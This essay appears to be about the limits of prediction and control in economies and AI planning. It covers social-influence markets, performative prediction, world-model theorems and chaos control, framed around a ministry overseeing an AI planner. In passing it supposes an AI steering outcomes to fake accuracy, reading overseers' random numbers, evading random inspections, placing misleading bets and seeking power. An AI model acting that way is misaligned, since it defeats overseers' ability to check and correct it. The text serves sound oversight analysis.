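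A fifth of the visitors chose songs without seeing what others had chosen. The researchers used each song's share of these downloads as a measure of its quality. They randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where visitors saw how often people in their own world had downloaded each song. Each world had about 700 visitors and began with the counts at zero. In the first experiment, with 7,149 people in late 2004, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, with 7,192 people, the most downloaded songs were at the top of the list.

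To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads, $m_i$, across all 28 pairs of worlds:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} \left| m_{i,j} - m_{i,k} \right|$$

A song that takes the same share in every world has a $u_i$ of zero. On average, songs' shares differed more between these worlds than between two random halves of the people who had chosen alone. The differences were larger still when the website ranked the songs by popularity. Popular songs also took a bigger share of the downloads. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

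Salganik and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that such markets have limits on prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". The worlds had similar visitors but not the same ones, and a forecaster who knew each visitor's taste and order of arrival might have predicted some of the differences. The experiment does show that knowing the songs and the general population is not enough, and no record company knows more than that before a release.

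Forecasters can also wait for early results before making a prediction. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the original data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They found that when the website ranked songs by popularity, the earliest visitors' choices predicted later success better than the songs' quality did. Forecasters could therefore have spotted the hits early, although nobody could have named them beforehand.

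*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up experiment with 12,207 people in which the researchers inverted the popularity figures, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the best songs eventually recovered.

Later work suggests that much of the unpredictability came from how the website displayed the songs. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues found in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012) that the download counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) found no effect of social influence in a test with only ten songs, probably because visitors could listen to every song and didn't need anyone's advice. It also cites a related experiment in which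 an item's position had twice the effect of social influence. According to the analysis in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015), a market like this becomes almost fully predictable if the website ranks songs by quality.

Whoever controls the ranking can therefore make the result easier or harder to predict. In the ministry's retraining scheme, one course might fill and another stay empty because early applicants happened to choose the first. If officials hide the enrolment figures, or list courses by how many graduates find work, they and the AI may be able to forecast the result more accurately.

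AI systems may make this problem worse. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13 language models in place of people, using the titles and lyrics of 48 new songs. Each population consisted of thousands of copies of one model with different invented personalities. The models' choices moved much further from their independent judgements than people's had. Models without step-by-step reasoning produced results more than twice as unpredictable as those of the human groups, while the results of reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable on average.

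The comparison with people is rough, since the visitors in the original experiment heard music and the models only read lyrics. More capable models were less prone to herding, and better models than any of those tested are now available. Still, officials who ask several AI systems to review a plan should have each one reach its judgement before it sees the others'.

### When a policy changes the rules

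People also react to government policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data may disappear once a government tries to use it, because the pattern depended on what people expected under the old policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

The standard example is inflation. Suppose that firms hire more people when prices rise faster than expected, because they mistake the general rise for stronger demand for their own products. Let $\pi$ be inflation, $\pi^e$ the inflation people expect, and $g$ the extra employment, all in percentage points:

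$$g = 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

In the past, people expected 2% inflation, and each point above that came with half a point of extra employment. A ministry that looks only at this record might aim for 6% inflation, hoping for two extra points of employment. But once firms and unions expect 6%, inflation is no longer higher than expected, and the extra jobs disappear. The record was accurate, but it came from a time when nobody was using inflation to raise employment.

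The equation above predicts the failure correctly because it includes expectations, so the Lucas critique doesn't rule out modelling. But it does mean that more data of the same kind may not help. An AI could study forty years of fuel prices under a subsidy that everybody expected to continue and learn little about how people will behave once it ends. Records from countries that have ended similar subsidies, or a trial in one region, would be more useful. Officials who review the plan can ask which of its forecasts assume that people's expectations won't change.

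### Forecasts that come true after publication

Forecasts can change the behaviour they predict. For example, drivers switch to a road when they hear a forecast that it will be quiet. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself.

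In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Let $\hat{y}$ be the published forecast of the share of drivers who will take a bridge, and $R(\hat{y})$ the share who take it after hearing the forecast. Suppose that

$$R(\hat{y}) = 0.8 - 0.6\,\hat{y}$$

If the forecast is that nobody will take the bridge, 80% of drivers take it. If the forecast is 80%, only 32% do. But if the forecast is 50%, 50% do, so the forecast is right.

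Such a forecast exists whenever $R$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the response. The share of drivers can't be below 0 or above 1, so $R(\hat{y}) - \hat{y}$ is at least zero when the forecast is 0 and at most zero when it is 1. Because this difference is also continuous, it must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast equals the outcome.

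*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some authors think the assumption of continuity is so unrealistic for societies that the result rarely applies. The assumption seems reasonable for a large crowd of drivers who each have a slightly different tolerance for traffic, but it is less plausible when one powerful actor responds to the forecast. For example, if the police close the bridge whenever the forecast reaches 50%, and everyone crosses whenever it is lower, no single forecast can be right.

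The proof also doesn't provide a way to find the right forecast without knowing $R$. A natural method is to publish the last outcome as the next forecast. For the bridge, this gives 0%, 80%, 32%, 61%, 44%, 54% and so on, and the error shrinks by 40% each time. If each one-point rise in the forecast lowered the outcome by more than one point, the forecasts would swing further and further from 50%.

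In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended this idea to machine learning and called it performative prediction. A company may train a model on data about its customers, use it to decide how to treat them, and so change the data that it will later judge the model on. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if

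$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model. The other two numbers describe the formula that scores its errors: $\gamma$ is how sharply the score worsens as the model moves away from the best one, and $\beta$ is how much the data affect the direction in which training changes the model. With a squared-error score, both are 1 for the bridge and $\varepsilon$ is 0.6, so the forecasts settle. The theorem also assumes that the score has a single well-defined minimum, which is not generally true of large neural networks.

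*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removed the need for continuity by allowing forecasts to be partly random. In the police example, a forecaster could announce 49% on about half the days and 50% on the others. Everyone crosses on the 49% days and nobody on the 50% days, so the forecast is right on average but badly wrong every day. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always learn from experience to pass a wide range of such statistical tests, however abruptly people react.

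The police example suggests that passing these tests is not enough. Perdomo shows that a forecast can agree with the outcomes in every such test and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes. Suppose depositors believe whatever an official forecaster announces about their banks. If the forecaster gives each bank a 50% chance of failing, half of them fail. If the forecaster announces that the banks are safe, nobody withdraws their money and the banks survive. The 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as forecast, but the forecast of safety is more accurate and better for everyone.

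### Learning and steering

The bank example shows that there are two ways to forecast accurately. A forecaster can learn what people are going to do, or can push them towards whatever is easiest to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two for a new model $\theta$ that replaces an old model $\phi$:

$$\text{error after release} = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

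$D(\phi)$ is how people behave under the old model, $D(\theta)$ is how they behave under the new one, and Risk is the average error. The new model's error can be lower because the model fits present behaviour better or because it changes behaviour to fit its predictions.

So a record of accurate forecasts does not give the ministry enough reason to trust the AI. If the AI forecasts that a region will decline, and banks stop lending there as a result, the region will decline. Data collected afterwards will seem to confirm that the AI understood the economy. Officials could keep a random selection of its forecasts sealed until the outcomes are known. If the sealed forecasts are much less accurate than the published ones, some of the AI's apparent skill comes from its influence.

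People's reactions to forecasts affect an AI planner and its human overseers differently. They can help the planner if people believe its forecasts and any outcome will serve its purpose as long as it is predictable. They make the overseers' work harder, because overseers have to judge what would have happened without the planner. But the planner's influence depends on people's trust, and people may stop listening to an AI that they think is manipulating them.

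### An opponent who flips a coin

Unlike drivers, opponents care whether anyone can predict them. The simplest model of this is matching pennies, a game in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ.

Suppose that the other player chooses heads with probability $p$ and the matcher chooses heads with probability $q$. The matcher wins with probability

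$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

If $p$ is one half, the chance of winning is one half whatever $q$ is. A superintelligence that has studied every game ever played will win no more often than a child, because the opponent's choices contain no pattern to learn. The limit would hold even for a forecaster with unlimited computing power, as long as it couldn't see the coin.

However, the protection depends on real randomness. If the opponent chooses heads 55% of the time, a matcher who notices can always choose heads and win 55% of the games. Over 1,000 games, that gives the matcher a 99.9% chance of finishing ahead. People who try to be random without help usually leave patterns, such as switching too often after a run of heads. A capable AI could presumably learn these patterns faster than a person could.

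Institutions can do much better, because they can use dice or a random number generator. Some tax authorities already choose part of their audits at random. But institutions randomise only a few of their decisions, and most people and organisations have good reasons to be predictable. Companies publish prices, workers sign contracts and ministries announce budgets because others need to rely on them. The Dutch survey predicted births as well as it did because many people acted on the plans they had described to interviewers. Matching pennies is therefore a poor model of most of an economy. It fits best where people are in direct conflict, as in war, tax evasion, some financial trading and a struggle over control of an AI.

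Even in a conflict, the best strategy seldom gives every option the same probability. Suppose that a guard can protect only one of two vaults, which hold $9 million and $1 million, and a thief can try only one. The guard should choose the larger vault with 90% probability. The thief then expects to gain $0.9 million from either vault, because the larger one has a 10% chance of being unguarded and the smaller one has a 90% chance. The thief can predict the guard's position correctly 90% of the time but can't use this to increase the expected gain.

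A stronger player may also be able to change the game. A thief with enough accomplices can rob both vaults, and a thief who has bribed the guard knows where the guard will be. An AI that can read the random numbers its overseers use could likewise predict their choices, so the overseers would have to generate those numbers somewhere the AI can't access.

With that precaution, officials can check an AI without being able to predict it. If they thoroughly inspect a random 10% of its actions, an AI that breaks the rules 22 times has about a 90% chance of being caught, however intelligent it is, as long as the inspectors recognise violations. But an AI that needs to break the rules only once has a 90% chance of getting away with it. Random checks are a good defence against repeated small violations, but officials would have to inspect every irreversible action.

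## How accurate a model a long plan needs

The finance ministry's plan depends on how employers, unions and motorists will respond to dozens of measures, and it may fail if the AI misjudges their responses. Other tasks don't require a model of the other side, such as playing against an opponent who tosses a fair coin. Since 1970, researchers have tried to prove how much a successful planner must know about the system it acts on.

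### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that responds to events in a system, as an airport's control tower responds to the positions of aircraft. Events and responses together determine the outcome $z$. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

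$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same event in the same way, so its responses are a function of the system's events.

All of the responses that one of the best regulators makes to a given event must lead to the same outcome. If two responses led to different outcomes, shifting some probability from one response to the other would make the outcome probabilities more uneven and lower the entropy, so the regulator couldn't have been one of the best. It can therefore use just one response to each event without doing any worse.

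This is much less than the paper's title implies. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators might do just as well without being models, though they would be unnecessarily complex. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the function may be constant. Suppose somebody wants a room equally dark in all weathers, and closing the shutters achieves this. The best regulator keeps the shutters closed all year, and by the theorem's standard it is a model of the weather. Low entropy is also a poor measure of a ministry's success, since employment doesn't vary in an economy where everyone is permanently unemployed.

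*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a replacement theorem. Whenever an agent can keep a system within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently describe the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they are as much a part of the observer's description as of the agent. The ministry can't use either theorem to work out how accurate its AI's model has to be.

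### A bound on the error

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a way to quantify how accurate a model a long plan needs. Their environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is an agent's account of how its actions change its environment. Here, it is a set of estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of these probabilities.

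The agent's goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. It doesn't measure time, because a single sub-goal may take many actions. The failure rate $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible one:

$$\Pr(\text{agent succeeds}) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\Pr(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

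With a $\delta$ of 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as any agent could. If this holds for every goal up to depth $n$, anyone can calculate a world model from the agent's choices alone, and each estimate satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

To see why, imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens with probability $P$ on each push. The robot has an either-or goal. It must press a red or a green button and then push the door 20 times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it pressed green and the door opens more than $k$ times.

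When $k$ is 0, green is the better choice unless the door hardly ever opens. As $k$ rises, a perfect robot switches to red once $k$ is high enough that red is more likely to succeed than green. If it switches when $k$ reaches 7, $P$ must be between about 0.33 and 0.38. The robot's choice of button for each value of $k$ is enough to estimate $P$, so nobody has to watch it push the door. An imperfect robot may choose the wrong button when red and green are nearly equally likely to succeed, which makes the estimate less precise. One can estimate every other probability in the same way by changing the action and the outcome in the goal.

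A goal with twenty pushes has a depth of 41, with one sub-goal for the button and two for each push (reaching the door and pushing it, then getting the required result). In general, $n$ sub-goals allow $(n-1)/2$ pushes. Apart from the factor $1-\delta$, the bound is the standard error of an estimate of $P$ from watching that many pushes. So an agent that is competent at long goals must know roughly as much about the door as a person who has watched as many pushes as those goals contain.

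For a probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | Pushes | Error if $\delta = 0.1$ | Error if $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.105 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0.0105 | 0.032 |

An agent must have an accurate model if it achieves very deep goals even a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

The theorem also works in reverse. Suppose that nobody can learn a probability near 0.5 to within an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. For a failure rate of 10%, rearranging the bound gives

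$$n - 1 \;\leq\; \frac{2P(1-P)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\delta)} = \frac{0.5}{0.01 \times 0.9} \approx 56$$

No agent, however intelligent, could then be this competent at all goals with a depth of 57 or more. If people found a way to learn the probability to within 0.05, the limit would rise to about 223. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents can be general only in domains where it is feasible to learn a model.

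The bound is much weaker for rare events. If a measure has a one in a thousand chance of causing a banking crisis, an agent with a failure rate of 10% at depth 51 could misjudge that chance by 0.0067, more than six times its true value, and so could treat the crisis as impossible. The depth must exceed about 2,200 before the theorem guarantees that the agent knows a crisis is possible. An AI may therefore be good at fairly long plans and still overlook the disasters its overseers worry about most.

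Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent with only immediate goals need not reveal any such model. If the robot must open a door on its next move and can pull either of two levers, it only has to know which lever is more likely to work. It will choose the same lever whether that lever works 90% of the time or 9%. So even if the robot always chooses perfectly, its choices put no useful limit on how likely either lever is to work.

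### Ignorance and bad luck

The failure rate measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible one, so the theorem's limit applies to failures caused by ignorance, not bad luck. Suppose the goal is for a fair coin to land heads ten times in a row. Every agent, including the best possible one, succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, so every agent has a failure rate of zero even though it almost always misses the goal.

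How much of a system's unpredictability counts as luck depends on how the modeller describes the system. If the states of a pinball table include the ball's exact position and speed, the best possible agent can use details that no real player could measure. If the states record only which disk the ball is near, the next bounce is random, but a player can learn the odds from experience. Coarse-graining like this can therefore remove the need for impossibly precise measurements, provided that the odds are stable.

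### What the theorem assumes about the world

The theorem leaves out most of what makes economies difficult. It assumes a fixed list of states, whereas Landgrebe and Smith argue that new kinds of things keep appearing. It assumes that probabilities never change, but in an economy they often do, and the Lucas critique is about patterns that disappear once a government relies on them. It assumes that the agent sees everything that matters, whereas the Dutch registers didn't record who wanted a child. It also assumes that there are no traps.

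The proof relies especially on the absence of traps, because the robot must be able to return to the door and push it again. Nobody could ask an AI to abandon a country's currency 25 times and count how often a crisis followed. For a step that can't be repeated, the theorem gives no figure for how much a competent planner must know.

Richens and colleagues expect the limits on agents to be even tighter in realistic environments. A 2024 proof by Richens and Everitt gives this some support. It shows that an agent able to cope with a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a model of what causes what. Coping with such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. For example, if wages and prices always rise in the same month, an AI can plan well without knowing which drives the other, but if the government freezes wages, it needs to know. The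 expectation is reasonable, though Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that a theorem about a fixed list of states can't settle whether such a list exists.

The result may hold in practice even when some of its assumptions fail. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. A simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as goal depth increased, about as fast as the theorem's bound does.

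### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because a robot that tosses a coin to choose its button always succeeds at least half as often as the best robot, without knowing anything about the door. The bound on the error is also looser. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, it rises from 0.105 to about 0.19 at depth 51, but only from 0.0105 to about 0.013 at depth 5,001.

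Cifuentes also showed that the theorem holds when the agent can't see which state it is in. Surprisingly, this includes environments in which all the states look the same. The theorem still holds there because the goals have no deadline. A robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door 20 times, so its only real decision is which button to press, and to choose, it must know how often the door opens.

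As Cifuentes acknowledges, the agent may achieve such a goal without detecting it. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, it might not need the true probabilities. A penalty for taking too long could also invalidate the result. The ministry's goals have deadlines, and officials judge them by published statistics, so the extension may not apply to the ministry's AI. It also still assumes a finite environment with fixed rules and no traps.

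Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. These goals have the form "either the door opens several times in a row, or it stays shut several times in a row". An agent may therefore need a good model even if it is competent at only a much narrower range of tasks than Richens and colleagues assumed.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in, like a delivery robot that may be in a small town or a big city. If the best turn at the same crossroads is left in one place and right in the other, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that distinguishes them. But the robot stays in the same town or city for the whole trip, so the result doesn't cover an economy whose rules change halfway through the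 plan.

### Reading a model off an AI's choices

These proofs suggest a way for officials to find out what an AI expects. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets about things the agent will be able to observe. Suppose the ministry wants to know how likely unemployment is to stay below 6% if the fuel subsidy ends. It could ask the AI to choose between a bet on that outcome and a lottery ticket with a 5% chance of winning, then 15%, and so on up to 95%. The point at which the AI starts to prefer the ticket shows the probability it is relying on. A single bet at even odds would show only whether the AI thinks the outcome is more likely than not.

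Nayebi proved that with $K$ evenly spaced tickets and an average failure rate of $\bar\delta$ on these bets, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

$$2\bar{\delta} + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

With ten tickets and an average failure rate of 1%, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.15. Unlike Richens and colleagues' result, Nayebi's only requires the agent to do well on average, so it still holds if the agent makes a few bad bets.

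The guarantee depends on the AI betting well, which officials can't confirm for events that haven't happened yet. If the AI is mistaken about the economy but acts consistently on its beliefs, the method of Richens and colleagues recovers those beliefs instead of the truth. That would still be useful, because officials could compare the AI's beliefs with the forecasts in its plan. But an AI that wanted the ministry to approve the plan could place misleading bets.

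Officials also couldn't recover the AI's whole model of an economy. A description with only 100 yes-or-no features has about $10^{30}$ possible states, so they would have to choose a few important probabilities to ask about. They might also need many answers for each one if the AI chooses partly at random. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a version of this as an open problem: how many sampled choices it takes to recover an agent's model of cause and effect. It also notes that such theorems don't establish whether or how an agent represents its model internally.

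### General competence and a single plan

The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to a given depth, which is very demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues proved in *World Models in Pieces* (2026) that an imperfect agent cannot keep its failure rate below a fixed level at all depths if it doesn't randomise and bases each decision only on its goal and the current state. Small weaknesses add up, so an agent that completes one kind of sub-goal 99% as often as the best possible agent will complete 100 of them in a row only about 37% as often.

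A planner with one goal can manage with a far less accurate model. Lu and colleagues gave an agent an incomplete model of a maze with 625 positions and tested which parts of the model were accurate. When they put a key and a door in the accurate parts, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper in parts that had failed the test, it wandered erratically and often got stuck in loops. Errors elsewhere in the model didn't matter as long as the agent's route avoided them. The test is less useful to the ministry because the examiner must know the true probabilities or have good estimates of them.

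Other work supports the same conclusion. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that competence at a limited set of tasks implies only a partial model, which covers the actions relevant to those tasks. According to *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a model used for planning only has to be right about what affects the value of the options being considered. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that such a model can lead to the best possible policy while ignoring many aspects of the environment.

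The difficulty of modelling an economy is therefore a serious obstacle for an AI that has to be good at everything in it. It limits a single plan only where the plan depends on something the AI doesn't know, and even there a rough estimate may be enough. Suppose the AI believes there is a 20% to 60% chance that ending the fuel subsidy will cause riots. If paying cash to poor households is the best policy across that whole range, the AI doesn't need a better estimate.

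Some single plans do require precise estimates. If a plan has 50 steps and every one must succeed, its chance of success is about 1 in 13 when each step works 95% of the time, but only about 1 in 194 when each works 90% of the time. Unless it can correct failures along the way, an AI that can't distinguish 90% from 95% can't tell whether such a plan is risky or nearly hopeless.

The AI also has an advantage over its overseers because it chooses the plan. It can look for one that relies on the parts of the economy it understands best, while officials need something closer to general competence because they must be ready to judge whatever it proposes. They can reduce this disadvantage by refusing plans that depend on relationships they can't check. But an AI that wanted to seize power wouldn't submit its plan for approval, and it might choose one that relied on things it knew and the officials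 didn't. Evidence that an AI plans badly for the economy as a whole would be little reason to expect such a plan to fail.

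## Steering by correction instead of forecast

A 50-step plan whose steps each work 90% of the time almost always fails if every step has to work the first time. But if the planner notices each failure and can retry the step once, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan succeeds about 60% of the time, even though the planner's model is no better. Engineers call this feedback control, which means repeatedly observing and correcting instead of deciding every action in advance.

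Feedback control also works on systems that nobody can forecast far ahead. Someone balancing a broom on their palm can't predict which way it will lean in ten seconds, but they can keep it upright for minutes by moving their hand before it leans too far.

### Holding a chaotic system still

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to do the same with a chaotic system. Such a system never settles down, but it has states where it would stay forever, and cycles it would repeat forever, if it hit them exactly. These states and cycles are unstable, like an upright broom. The system wanders close to each one again and again, so a controller can wait until it comes near a desirable one and then hold it there with small adjustments.

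The logistic map, a simple model of an animal population, shows how this works:

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the population in year $n$ as a share of its maximum, and $r$ is a growth rate. When $r$ is 3.9, the population is chaotic. It would stay constant only at $x^* = 1 - 1/r$, or about 0.744. A small deviation $e$ from that value becomes about $(2 - r)e = -1.9e$ the next year, so it nearly doubles and changes sign. A deviation of 0.001 grows to about 0.36 in nine years.

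Suppose that a gamekeeper can change $r$ slightly by putting out more or less food. A change of $\delta r$ alters next year's population by $x^*(1 - x^*)\,\delta r$, or about $0.19\,\delta r$. The gamekeeper therefore cancels the error by choosing

$$-1.9\,e + 0.19\,\delta r = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta r \approx 10\,e$$

If the population is 0.005 too high, the gamekeeper raises $r$ by 0.05. The next deviation is then about 0.0002, whereas without the change it would have been almost 0.01. The next adjustment is therefore only about 0.002, and after that there is hardly anything left to correct.

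The gamekeeper never looks more than a year ahead and needs only three numbers: the target, the rate at which errors grow near it, and the effect of changing $r$. Ott and colleagues explain that a controller can estimate all three from past measurements, without knowing the system's equations. Within months, experimenters used this method to control a physical system and switch it between two cycles at will.

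Small adjustments work only near the target, though, so the controller may have to wait. A gamekeeper who can change $r$ by at most 0.05 can act only when the population comes within 0.005 of the target, which may take a hundred years or so. Halving the largest possible adjustment roughly doubles the average wait. Ott and colleagues also found that an occasional large shock can push the system too far from the target for the controller to correct. The system then moves chaotically until it happens to come close again.

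Chaos can be an advantage for control, because a chaotic system contains infinitely many unstable cycles and a controller can choose among them with small adjustments. In a stable system, a small adjustment produces only a small change. But the method can only hold a system in states it already visits. If a country's economy sometimes passes through low inflation and high employment together, the finance ministry might learn to keep it there. The ministry couldn't use the method to reach a level of income that the economy would never come near by itself.

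### What steering costs

Suppose the gamekeeper can't see the animals and relies on a yearly message from a warden. A message of only "too many" or "too few" contains one bit of information and halves the range of possible populations. The range then grows 1.9 times over the year, so it ends up 5% smaller and the gamekeeper can keep control. If the warden sent such a message only every other year, the range would grow more between messages than each message could reduce it, and the gamekeeper would lose control.

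Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give the general rule, which they credit to Nair and Evans. Engineers know it as the data-rate theorem. To stabilise a linear system, in which errors grow by the same factor however large they are, a controller must receive more than a certain number of bits $R$ per step:

$$R > \sum_{|\eta_i| \geq 1} \log_2 |\eta_i|$$

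The $\eta_i$ are the factors by which errors grow in each unstable direction. Near the logistic map's fixed point, the only such factor is 1.9, so the minimum is $\log_2 1.9$, or about 0.93 bits a year. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports that the same formula holds for keeping a nonlinear system at a fixed point, but describes bringing it back from far away as a fundamentally different problem.

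A controller with barely enough information can only keep the system roughly in place. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that one bit per step is enough whenever the growth factor $a$ is at least 1 and less than 2, even if very large shocks sometimes occur. In the simplest case, where no shock is larger than $B$, the controller can eventually keep the deviation below

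$$\frac{B}{1 - a/2}$$

For a growth factor of 1.9, this is 20 times the largest shock. A second bit per step would reduce it to about 1.9 times that shock.

Steering a system like this is much easier than forecasting it. A forecast 100 steps ahead requires an initial measurement about $10^{28}$ times finer than the acceptable error, or about 93 bits of information at the start. Steering for 100 steps also takes about 93 bits, but the controller can collect them from a hundred crude observations along the way. By observing frequently, it can keep the system under control indefinitely, whereas greater precision extends a forecast very little.

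The minimum number of bits needed for control is low. If errors in 1,000 separate parts of an economy each grew by a factor of 1.9 a month, the controller would need at least 926 bits a month, which would fit in a single text message. However, the theorem assumes that the controller knows how the system works. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that the minimum also depends on how uncertain the controller is about how the system works. Control can still be possible under uncertainty. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) describes a strategy that uses a finite number of bits to stabilise a system whose growth factor is unpredictable.

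Delay is a more serious problem for a ministry. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapts Ott and colleagues' method to systems that move as fast as the controller can act, by working out each correction one or more cycles in advance. But that requires a forecast, and any measurement error grows before the correction is applied. If the warden's count reaches the gamekeeper five years late, a counting error of 0.001 will have grown to about 0.025, five times the largest deviation the gamekeeper can correct.

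A controller also needs enough different responses, a rule that W. Ross Ashby published in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. Suppose that 12 kinds of shock can hit an economy, that the ministry has three possible responses, and that under any one response different shocks always lead to different outcomes. The ministry then can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below $12/3 = 4$, however it matches responses to shocks. To guarantee a single outcome, it would need 12 responses.

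The law doesn't apply when one response deals with many disturbances. Closed shutters, for example, keep a room dark in any weather. Similarly, officials who can only respond to an AI by stopping it don't need a different response for each way it could go wrong, as long as stopping it always leaves the country in an acceptable state. It may not do so if the AI is halfway through replacing the tax system.

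### Steering simulated weather

Forecasters regularly correct their weather models with new observations, so that the simulated atmosphere stays close to the real one. *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect* (Miyoshi, 2026) treats weather control as the reverse process, in which people would correct the real atmosphere to keep it close to a simulated one they prefer.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried this on the three equations that Lorenz published in 1963. The system circles one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular intervals. Miyoshi and Sun let one run of the equations stand in for nature. The controller had to keep that run on one wing for 8,000 time steps, in which it would otherwise have switched more than 40 times. The controller received only measurements with random errors, taken every eight steps.

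After each measurement, the controller ran three slightly different forecasts. If any of them switched wings, it nudged the system in a direction calculated from the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't. With forecasts four circuits long and nudges about 3.5% as large as the typical measurement error, it succeeded in 39 of 40 trials. Random nudges were ineffective, and nudges ten times larger worked in only 21 trials.

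The controller still had to forecast, though it never had to predict all 8,000 steps. It rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than about two and a half circuits, roughly the time a natural switch takes, because a small nudge needs time to grow.

Miyoshi and Sun also found that the controller could succeed by pushing only one of the three variables, $z$, even though observing $z$ alone isn't enough to track the system. The best variable to observe may therefore differ from the best one to change. In a follow-up, *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (2023), Sun, Miyoshi and Richard used small nudges to avoid extreme events in another of Lorenz's models, again with incomplete and imperfect observations.

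*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) moved from toy models to a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, the controller made a one-hour forecast and removed water vapour from the lowest layer of air wherever this seemed most likely to weaken the storm. It worked in five of six settings and failed in the one that allowed the smallest interventions. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier proposal to cool the ocean surface would have needed around 100,000.

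That experiment was still far easier than controlling a real storm. The controller had measurements of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km, and its forecasts came from the same model that generated the storm. The interventions were equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%, and the equipment would have had to be moved every hour. Sawada and colleagues say they have not shown that people can control cyclones.

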